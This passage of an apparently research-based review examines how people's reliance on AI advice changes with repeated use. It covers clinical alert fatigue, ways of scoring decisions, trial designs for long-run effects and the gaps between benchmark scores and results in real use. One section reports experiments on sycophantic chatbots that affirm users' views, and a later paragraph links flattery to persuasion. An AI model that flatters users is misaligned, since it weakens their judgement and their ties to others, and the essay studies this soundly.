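These are differences between clinicians, and fatigue is only one possible reason for them. Suppose a doctor gets an average of 3.2 reminders per visit, the typical number in the study, and accepts only the useful ones. If the clinic adds one useless reminder to every visit, she still accepts the same number, but out of 4.2. Her acceptance rate falls by 24% although her behaviour hasn't changed. This is close to the 30% found in the study and within its margin of error.

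Rejections of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret, because a doctor who had a good reason to reject a reminder the first time may have the same reason the next time. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and couldn't check which were appropriate, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians were rejecting good advice.

The researchers also followed six new reminders, each in use for at least six months, and found no decline in acceptance. This is evidence against the idea that clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert. But the clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so their staff may already have been tired of reminders before these six appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians might have lost interest in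 those alerts or recruited the most suitable patients first.

False alarms seem to be a particular problem in hospitals. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off, and could then miss a patient who was getting worse. In the joint accuracy identity, frequent false alarms can lower *c* because staff also stop acting on correct alarms.

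Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. One participant felt no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them. A hospital that surveyed its staff only about fatigue could mistake this lack of fatigue for a sign that its alerts were working well.

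Studies of alerts provide little evidence about how clinicians handle an AI that interprets images. The colonoscopy study covers months of real AI use, but its main result concerns examinations without AI. To find out whether a radiologist becomes worse at catching the AI's errors, a hospital would have to report that radiologist's decisions each month, separately for images the AI got right and images it got wrong.

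### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophantic AI as AI that actively affirms the user's views and reasoning. In the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day.

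People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others.

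Participants consistently reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, but these intentions didn't grow with repeated use. The only measure that rose from session to session was how well participants felt the chatbot understood them. The experiment therefore doesn't show increasing reliance, and the researchers recorded only intentions, not actions.

Random assignment rules out most other causes of the differences between groups, but it doesn't show how the chatbot produced them. People might have become less satisfied because the chatbot took their side in arguments and made others look worse. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after a single conversation, though blame could still build up over several weeks.

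The experiment didn't measure whether people made better or worse decisions, and many questions about relationships or careers have no agreed right answer. The credit-rating experiments by Lee and colleagues measured accuracy over about two months but didn't involve a chatbot.

Sycophancy could still affect accuracy, because people without feedback may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. A sycophantic chatbot agrees because the user has stated a view, so users could take it for an excellent adviser and become more confident in their mistakes.

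People may also choose a sycophantic adviser. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Conditions that seem to affect long-term reliance

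Reliance rose and stayed higher in Allegheny County, faded in Virginia and Kentucky, and varied by alert type in clinics. Time alone therefore doesn't determine how reliance changes. The settings differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but several conditions seem to matter.

Outside information probably helped the call workers most. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the workers had learned to interpret the county's records before they had a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. If the software had shown the data behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

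Friends and family can provide information about a personal decision that a chatbot lacks, because the chatbot usually gets only the user's side. People who turn to the chatbot instead lose a chance to discover that its advice is wrong.

Feedback may matter too. Hotline workers, like the judges, get one-sided feedback. They can learn that an investigation found nothing, but they can't easily learn whether a call they turned down should have been investigated.

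Incentives and workload may affect reliance through the effort that each response takes. In the experiment with tumour cells, pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time, whereas clinicians with more reminders accepted fewer of them. Both groups may have chosen the easier response under pressure, since using an estimate on the screen is quicker than counting cells, and dismissing a reminder is usually quicker than acting on it.

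The difference between the hotline and the courts may also be partly because a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label, while a Virginia judge could disregard a recommendation freely. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores are unlikely to change policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. But such a penalty would also discourage people from rejecting wrong advice. The hotline data cover only 17 months, so reliance there may have faded later.

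A clinic could test the role of effort by randomly assigning half of its doctors to give a reason when they dismiss an alert, and the other half to give one when they accept it. If effort matters, the first group should accept more alerts than the second, and following both for a year would show whether the gap grows. The clinic would also need independent reviewers to judge a random sample of the alerts, to see whether doctors were accepting more of the good advice or accepting more alerts regardless of quality.

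## How long-run effects are measured

Court, hotline and clinic records can show how often professionals followed advice, but not how the same people would have decided with less experience of the software. To measure a long-run effect, researchers have to score each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. They also have to compare long-time users of the AI with similar people who haven't used it for long.

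### Scoring a single decision

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* names four outcomes: correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental overriding (overriding right advice), corrective overriding (overriding wrong advice), and detrimental adherence (following wrong advice). When a question has only two possible answers, *c* in the joint accuracy identity is the share of right advice that people follow, and *k* is the share of wrong advice that they override.

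Joint accuracy alone doesn't show which of these outcomes has changed. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 images in their first month with the software and another 1,000 a year later. The software is right on 850 images in each set, and both radiologists have the same results in the first month.

| Outcome | Both, first month | Radiologist A, a year later | Radiologist B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
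| Correct adherence | 780 | 820 | 790 |
| Detrimental overriding | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrective overriding | 85 | 65 | 95 |
| Detrimental adherence | 65 | 85 | 55 |
| All correct decisions | 865 | 885 | 885 |
| All decisions that match the AI | 845 | 905 | 845 |

Both radiologists now make 20 more correct decisions. Radiologist A improved by following the software more often, whether it was right or wrong, while B became better at telling right advice from wrong. If the software's accuracy later fell to 70% and their habits stayed the same, A would get about 805 images right and B about 841.

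Many studies report only how often people's final decisions match the AI's. That measure would miss B's improvement, and it would show A's change but not whether the change was for the better.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, so Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, record the person's first judgement as well. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. In a negative consultation (right, wrong, wrong), the person starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and makes the wrong final decision. When all three are right, the person agrees with the AI but might have given the same answer without it.

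They applied this scheme to four medical studies with more than 300 participants in total. In each study, people gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions that people changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

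Agreement with the AI was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but people changed their minds four times as often in the X-ray study. The MRI readers mostly agreed because they had already reached the same answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. The X-ray figures are rough, since they come from seven orthopaedists who each judged 12 images.

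The influence index in the last row measures how far people moved towards the AI:

*influence index = adjusted agreement after the advice − adjusted agreement before it*

The adjustment removes the agreement that would occur by chance. If a radiologist and the software each mark half of the images as suspicious, they will agree on 50% even if both are guessing. Suppose they agree on 70% before he sees the advice and on 80% afterwards. The adjusted figures are (70 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.4 and (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6, and the index is the difference between them, 0.2.

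The index rises when people follow wrong advice as well as right advice, so a high value isn't necessarily good. The MRI result also looks doubtful, because Campagner and colleagues report an overall index of zero but values between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of readers. The share of changed decisions is more reliable evidence that the AI had little influence on the MRI readers.

Another measure, "appropriate influence", is meant to capture whether people responded to advice better than chance. The X-ray study scores −0.22, which is worse than chance, even though the odds of an error halved once people saw the advice. This may be partly because, when the person and the AI were both right from the start, the response counts as good only if the person became more confident. A radiologist who was already certain can't become more confident, so their correct answer lowers the score.

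Even a well-designed measure of influence can mislead over a long period, because people's first judgements may change too. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people's first answers drifted towards the AI's. If a radiologist's first judgements drift in the same way, he will agree with the software more often before seeing its advice, which leaves less room for the measure to rise. The measure could then fall from year to year while the software's total effect on him grows.

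### Four effects at one point in time

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Wang and Baiocchi define four for people who use an AI repeatedly. Each compares decisions made at the same time by people with different histories. Suppose a hospital has four similar groups of radiologists and measures their accuracy in the same week.

| History with the software | This week | Correct decisions |
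|---|---|---|
| Never had it | Without it | 80% |
| Never had it | With it for the first time | 86% |
| Always had it | With it | 82% |
| Always had it | Without it for the first time | 77% |

The four effects are differences between these figures.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always with the software, against never | 82 − 80 = +2 points |
| Immediate | With it for the first time, against never | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
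| Habituation | Always with it, against with it for the first time | 82 − 86 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Without it after always having it, against never | 77 − 80 = −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the 86% cancels out: (86 − 80) + (82 − 86) = 82 − 80. The software adds six points at first, and repeated use then removes four of those points. A hospital that measured only the global effect would find a gain of two points and might conclude that the software has never helped much.

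The opposite pattern can produce the same global effect. If the software lowered accuracy by three points on first use, and experience then raised it by five, the global effect would again be +2. But the remedies differ. If early use lowers accuracy, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use the AI on real cases, or a clearer interface. If the benefit fades, they suggest regular refresher training, or giving advice only on the cases where it is most likely to help.

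A negative habituation effect can have different causes. Suppose the software is right on 85% of images and that, on first use, *c* is 92% and *k* is 52%, which gives the 86% above. Accuracy would fall to 82% if radiologists caught fewer errors and *k* dropped to 25%, or if they started to ignore good advice and *c* dropped to about 87%. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened. Counting the four outcomes separately would also help, if researchers know the correct answers.

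If the software failed, radiologists who had always used it would drop from 82% to 77%, but only three of those five points are a skilling effect. Despite its name, this effect includes errors the radiologists adopted from the software as well as lost skill.

Comparing people in the same week matters because other things change over time. Suppose the software's global effect was +8 points in January, when nobody had used it before, and is +2 points now. The habituation effect explains four points of that decline. The other two come from the immediate effect, which has fallen from +8 to +6. New users now gain less than new users did in January, perhaps because unaided radiologists have improved with practice or because the mix of patients has changed. A hospital that only followed its first users from January onwards couldn't separate habituation from the fall in the immediate effect.

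### Staggering when people start and stop

Each radiologist can have only one of the four histories at a time, so researchers have to assign the histories at random. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start using a treatment at different times. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge, in which some groups also stop at different times. Their formula sets the size of each group to minimise the trial's worst-case expected error across all four effects. For a four-month trial with 160 radiologists, it gives roughly these group sizes:

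| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | 28 |
| Starts in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 19 |
| Starts in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 20 |
| Starts in month 4 | – | – | – | AI | 23 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | 24 |
| Stops in month 2 | AI | – | – | – | 14 |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 15 |
| Stops in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 17 |

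In month 3, the results of the 20 radiologists who have just started using the software show its effect on first use. The 24 who always have it and the 17 who will stop a month later have had the same access so far, so their combined results show its effect after long use. The habituation effect is the difference between the results of these 41 and those of the 20 new users. To measure the skilling effect, researchers compare the unaided results of the 15 who have just stopped with those of everyone who has never had the software.

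The double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple trial would. By month 4, only the "always" and "never" groups, 52 of the 160 radiologists, can still be used to estimate it. A simple trial that gave half of the radiologists the software throughout, and the other half never, would use all 160. If results varied equally in every group, the random error in month 4 would be about 1.8 times as large in the double wedge. The hospital would need about three times as many radiologists to match the simple trial's precision.

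If the hospital needs to measure all four effects on only one date, it could run the simple trial until the last month. It would then give the software to half of the radiologists who had never had it and take it away from half of those who had always had it. Each of the four histories would have 40 radiologists. The hospital would learn how large the habituation effect was after three months, but not whether it had grown steadily or appeared in the first week.

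Either version needs software that follows each person's schedule and records its recommendations even when it doesn't display them. Without that record, nobody can tell how often unaided radiologists would have agreed with the software. Another difficulty is that radiologists who have never used the software may hear about its mistakes from colleagues and be more suspicious when they first use it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole hospitals or departments to a schedule when people are likely to influence one another, but a trial would then need many hospitals.

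Most researchers don't try to measure long-run effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial exposed at least some people to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. The count is slightly uncertain because the AI tool Elicit did the searching, screening and first round of data extraction. When Wang checked the extracted data, she corrected the entry on whether the trial had examined this for 36 trials.

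### Why randomising each decision misleads

In 52 of those trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, usually by choosing at random for each case whether to show the person the algorithm's advice. This needs fewer people, because everyone makes both assisted and unassisted decisions. But because everyone switches between the two, the trial contains nobody who is fully used to the AI and, after the first few cases, almost nobody who is new to it.

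Raji and Liu argued in 2025 that carry-over between decisions, together with cognitive biases and the choice of design, can distort the estimated effect. Wang and Baiocchi credit them with the argument and extend it from people's decisions to the outcomes of those decisions. One of their models describes people who agree with the AI more as they gain experience of it. When such a person sees the AI's advice,

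*chance of agreeing with the AI = q + u + v·x*

Here *q* is how often the person would agree with the AI without seeing its advice, *u* is the increase on first seeing advice, and *v* is the further increase that comes with full exposure. Past exposure, *x*, runs from 0 to 1. It starts at 0, moves part of the way towards 1 after each assisted case, and part of the way back towards 0 after each unassisted one. It approaches 1 for someone who always has the AI, but fluctuates around 0.5 for someone who has it on a random half of cases, however long the trial lasts.

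Suppose an AI is right on 85% of cases with two possible answers, and people are equally likely to agree with it when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who agrees with it 90% of the time is then correct on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of cases.

| | Exposure *x* | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | – | 70% | 64.0% |
| With advice for the first time | 0 | 80% | 71.0% |
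| With advice, after having it on half of past cases | 0.5 | 85% | 74.5% |
| With advice, after always having it | 1 | 90% | 78.0% |

The true global effect after long use is 78.0 − 64.0 = 14.0 points. A long trial that randomised each decision would compare 74.5% with 64.0% and report 10.5 points, which is 3.5 too few. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the bias in a very long trial gives the same answer. With *a* for the AI's accuracy and *p* for the share of cases with advice, the bias is

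*−(1 − p)(2a − 1)v = −0.5 × 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.035*

A shorter trial can give a less accurate estimate because it includes cases judged before people had adapted. Suppose each person judges 50 cases, and each case moves *x* a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0. The formulas then give an estimate of 9.8 points, while the true effect of constant assistance averages 12.6 points over the trial and is 14.0 points on the last case.

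Wang and Baiocchi call this their automation-bias model, but in the example people become more accurate as they agree with the AI more often. This follows from the assumption that agreement doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. Each extra agreement is then correct 85% of the time and replaces a decision that would have been correct 15% of the time. Under this assumption, more agreement improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

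A model of harmful overreliance needs separate rates of agreement with right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and long use makes people 2 percentage points more likely to follow its right advice and 20 points more likely to follow its wrong advice. People's accuracy gains 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points and loses 0.15 × 20 = 3.0 points, so it falls by 1.3 points even though overall agreement rises by 4.7 points. If agreement had instead risen by 4.7 points for both right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by 3.3 points.

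The bias also changes direction. A trial that gives people half the exposure would measure only about half of the 1.3-point loss, so it would make the AI look better than it is. None of Wang and Baiocchi's three models covers this case. In their alert-fatigue model, people agree with the AI less after seeing it err, whether or not its current advice is right. In their calibration model, people get better at telling right advice from wrong.

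Their models also assume that using the AI doesn't change unaided decisions. If it does, the unassisted cases in such a trial no longer show how people would decide if they had never used the AI. In the hospital with four groups of radiologists, the global effect was +2 points, habituation lowered assisted accuracy by four points, and loss of skill lowered unassisted accuracy by three. If using the software on half of their cases produces half of each change, people will be right on 84% of assisted cases and 78.5% of unassisted ones. The measured benefit would be 5.5 points, nearly three times the true effect, partly because using the software had made people less accurate without it.

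Randomising decisions can still be better for a small trial that only needs a rough global effect, because a slightly biased estimate may be closer to the truth than a very noisy one. Wang and Baiocchi simulated their automation-bias model with the same value of *v* as in the example. The double wedge had a smaller overall error than randomising decisions only when the trial had about 833 people or more. This threshold was about 175 people with *v* at 0.20 and about 3,678 with *v* at 0.05. The median trial in their review had 89 people. Even a larger trial that randomised each decision couldn't measure the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without strong assumptions about how people change.

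### When the study itself changes people

Researchers can account for practice and fatigue by including a group that works without AI, but many experiments have no such group, and most fit dozens of decisions into one sitting. Overreliance in these experiments could therefore result from the long series of tasks.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), 47 people each read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Exactly one prediction in every block of five was wrong, and the blocks came in random order. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

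In the single-session groups, the share of wrong predictions that people followed rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last, and the time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Because the order was random, later errors were no harder to spot on average, so people probably checked less as the series went on.

Splitting the series into short sessions didn't clearly help. In one analysis, people in the short sessions relied more on wrong predictions, on average, while another analysis showed no significant difference. Among those in short sessions who saw no explanations, overreliance fell slightly over the series, but this result comes from part of a small sample. Many participants found ten separate sessions annoying, so the short sessions may have been no less tiring.

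Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause. Long series may tire people and make them careless, or people may come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, regardless of how researchers arrange the tasks. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have everyone judge 50 cases in one sitting but give some people the AI only for the last ten. If this group followed wrong advice as often as people who had used the AI from the start, tiredness would be the more likely cause, whereas if they followed it less often, the cause would more likely be experience with the AI.

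How much this matters depends on the job. Radiologists who read screening mammograms work through long series of similar images, so we may learn something about them from carelessness in a 50-task experiment. A judge who sees a risk score a few times a day works under very different conditions.

### Artificial error rates

Researchers often set the AI's error rate in advance. They set it at 20% for the biographies, and at 20% or 30% in three of the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. People may check a more accurate AI less.

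One practical reason for the high error rates is that low rates produce too few errors for a precise estimate of *k*. An AI that is wrong in 2% of cases makes only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. An estimate of *k* from 20 errors has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points, compared with about ±7 points for 200 errors. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 28 decisions per person. At a 2% error rate, more than half of the people in a trial of that length would encounter no AI errors.

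One compromise is to have people work for months with an AI that makes errors at a realistic rate, then give them and people new to the AI the same test set with many more errors. The first few errors in the test would be the most informative, because people may become more alert once they notice the AI is wrong unusually often.

### Dropout, changing cases and updated models

Long studies lose participants, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose that after a year of using the software, 75 of 100 radiologists would judge 84% of images correctly and the other 25 would judge 76% correctly, for an average of 82%. If the weaker 25 leave before the final test, the average of those who remain is 84%. In the four-group example, where new users score 86%, the habituation effect would appear to be −2 points instead of −4. People may be especially likely to quit if their schedule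 takes the software away. Researchers can limit the problem by trying to test everyone they assigned, including those who have stopped taking part.

A change in the mix of cases distorts a comparison less if it affects every group at once. If a hospital starts screening older women in month 3, radiologists with and without the software will all see more of them, so a comparison within that month is still fair. It is no longer fair if the software influences who sees which patients, which may also have happened in the colonoscopy study.

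Updates to the AI are harder to handle, because Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. Suppose the software is poor at reading dense tissue until an update fixes the problem in month 3. Radiologists who have used it from the start may keep dismissing its marks on dense tissue, while new users have used only the improved version. The difference between the groups would still be real, but part of it would come from habits formed with the old version. A hospital that recorded which version made each recommendation could at least analyse the months before and after the update separately.

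The definitions are even harder to apply to chatbots, whose answers depend on what each user types and, in some cases, adapt to the user's preferences over time. Two people who have both "always had the AI" may therefore have received quite different advice. Wang and Baiocchi leave for future work the case where both the person and the AI adapt. Until someone extends the definitions, researchers could give chatbot users a fixed set of questions with prepared answers, some of them wrong, at the start of a study and again months later. This would show whether long-term users had become better or worse than new users at catching the same errors, but not how their own chatbots had changed.

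## Why a one-time benchmark score may not predict decision quality

Few hospitals can run a months-long trial before choosing an AI system, so they usually rely on a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test cases that the system gets right. This score is an estimate of *a*, the AI's accuracy, in the joint accuracy identity *Q = a·c + (1 − a)·k*. Joint accuracy also depends on how often people decide correctly when the AI is right (*c*) and when it is wrong (*k*), and both can change with experience. A hospital that picks the system with the higher score could therefore end up with worse decisions.

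### How a better score can come with worse decisions

Suppose system A is right on 85% of test images and system B on 90%. Suppose also that radiologists correct half of A's errors but only a tenth of B's, perhaps because B's errors are rarer and radiologists check its answers less.

| | System A at first | System A after long use | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (*a*) | 85% | 85% | 90% |
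| Correct decisions when the AI is right (*c*) | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Correct decisions when the AI is wrong (*k*) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Joint accuracy (*Q*) | 88.25% | 82.25% | 87.4% |

Across 2,000 images, radiologists make 17 more correct decisions with A than with B, although B has the better benchmark score. If they corrected more than 18.5% of B's errors instead of 10%, they would make more correct decisions with B. A modest change in *k*, which the benchmark doesn't measure, can reverse the ranking.

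In this example, *k* for system A falls from 50% to 10% with long use. That adds 120 wrong decisions per 2,000 images, while A's benchmark score stays the same. The radiologists are now less accurate than if they always followed A, which would give 85% accuracy. Rejecting some of A's correct advice lowers their accuracy by 4.25 percentage points, while correcting a few of its errors raises it by only 1.5.

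These figures are invented, so they show only that such a reversal is possible. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters comes close to a real example. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI decided no better than those with the 75% accurate AI, but chance could explain the small difference between the two groups.

### Accuracy on a test and accuracy in use

A benchmark can also give the wrong value for *a*. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface (API) that testers often use and through the chat window that the public uses. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Companies don't reveal exactly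 which model version answers in the chat window, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

In ordinary use, people also phrase questions in their own words. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a popular benchmark. Online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now well behind the best models.

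Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the person repeated the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it. In more than 300 conversations, people gave wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when tested alone. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. People often asked a related but different question, or left out information GPT-4o needed. Most of these failures therefore came from a lower *a* in use, and about a third from people who received the right answer and didn't use it.

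Tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The difference shrank to nine points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to five among people who first tried each question themselves. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how much the choice between them mattered to users. It also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with the AI. The correlation between the AI's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45, while Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if both came from the same distribution.

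Bean and colleagues found a larger gap between how language models perform alone and how people perform with their help in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. A hospital that offered patients such a chatbot because of its 94.9% score would have greatly overestimated how well patients would do with it.

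### The same AI accuracy with different results

An AI's accuracy is also a poor guide to joint accuracy unless we know who is using it and for what. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds.

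| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |

An AI had the same score on two tasks, but the accuracy of people using it differed by 21 percentage points between the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. On the hotel review task, people overruled the AI too often or in the wrong cases, and they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

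A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Collins cites in the debate over anchoring, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

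Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures are less certain than those from 2024.

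A more capable AI could lower joint accuracy if people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist orders a biopsy only when cancer is more likely than not. Leaving aside one bright spot on the image, he puts the odds at 5 to 1 against cancer. The spot triples the odds of cancer, which makes them 5 to 3 against, so he doesn't order a biopsy. Then the software marks the image because of the same spot. If he treats the mark as new evidence of equal strength, he triples the odds again, to 9 to 5 in favour of cancer, and orders the biopsy.

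*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with the person's, a stronger AI gives the person more evidence to count twice, which can make the final decisions less accurate. Someone who correctly allows for the overlap never does worse with the AI than the person or the AI would alone. The danger therefore comes from how people combine the evidence, so a developer who looks only at the AI's accuracy will miss it.

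Conversely, less accurate AIs may lead to better decisions. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a combination of specialised models produced higher joint accuracy than a standard model, although each specialist was less accurate alone. But the researchers simulated the human decisions, so real users might not benefit in the same way.

Two systems with equal scores can also differ in how persuasive their wrong answers are. When Jones and colleagues analysed their chatbot conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds. A benchmark that counts right answers would score a flattering system the same as an equally accurate one that doesn't flatter, even if users correct fewer of the flattering system's errors.

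### Updates that undo what users have learned

People who use a system for months may learn where it tends to fail. An update can make this knowledge wrong, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

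For example, suppose the old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on younger patients. The doctor checked its advice on those patients and corrected 40 of the errors, which left ten wrong decisions. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, whose advice she doesn't check, so she accepts every one. Her wrong decisions double, although the AI's errors have fallen by more than half.

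Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers who played a game of finding defective objects. An AI named Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead choose a reliable calculation that earned nothing. Workers who always accepted the advice would break even on average, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. They saw the result after every object.

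Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more than they would have without the update if the new version introduced no new errors, but less if it failed on objects that the old version had got right. In the latter case, their results stabilised again as they learned the new pattern of errors.

The payments help explain why. A worker who knew the old pattern would accept 80 of every 100 recommendations, all of them right, and earn $3.20. If all 15 of the new version's errors fell among those 80, a worker who kept the same habit would have 65 gains and 15 losses, and earn 20 cents. Accepting all 100 of the new version's recommendations would earn $1.

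This is direct evidence that a better AI can make people's results worse, at least for a while. But the researchers set a heavy penalty for errors and gave workers no way to recognise one except by its pattern. Radiologists, by contrast, can look at the image themselves, but they may take much longer to learn the new pattern because they often don't find out which recommendations were wrong.

Developers can measure how well an update fits what users already know:

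*compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right*

Suppose the old version is right on 850 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 900. If the new version fixes 50 old errors and adds none, its compatibility score is 850/850 = 1. If it fixes all 150 old errors but adds 100 new ones, the score is 750/850 ≈ 0.88. Both updates score 90% on the benchmark, but the one with new errors is much more likely to mislead experienced users.

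Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Updating a mature system would probably introduce fewer new errors. The researchers also added a training penalty for errors on cases the old model had got right. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

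### How much of the evidence comes from repeated use

The game measured how people adapted over 150 decisions. Bean et al. and *ChatBench* tested people in one session, so their results show a gap between how well the AI performs alone and how well people perform when they have just started using it. They can't show whether that gap grows or shrinks over a year.

The same is true of most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the designs of the meta-analysis's 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no ground-truth feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

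Berger and colleagues argue that these conditions make the combination of people and AI look worse than it could be. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, people with AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though this figure was uncertain. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that *k* always falls with experience, as it does in the example of system A. If people find out which advice was wrong, *k* may rise.

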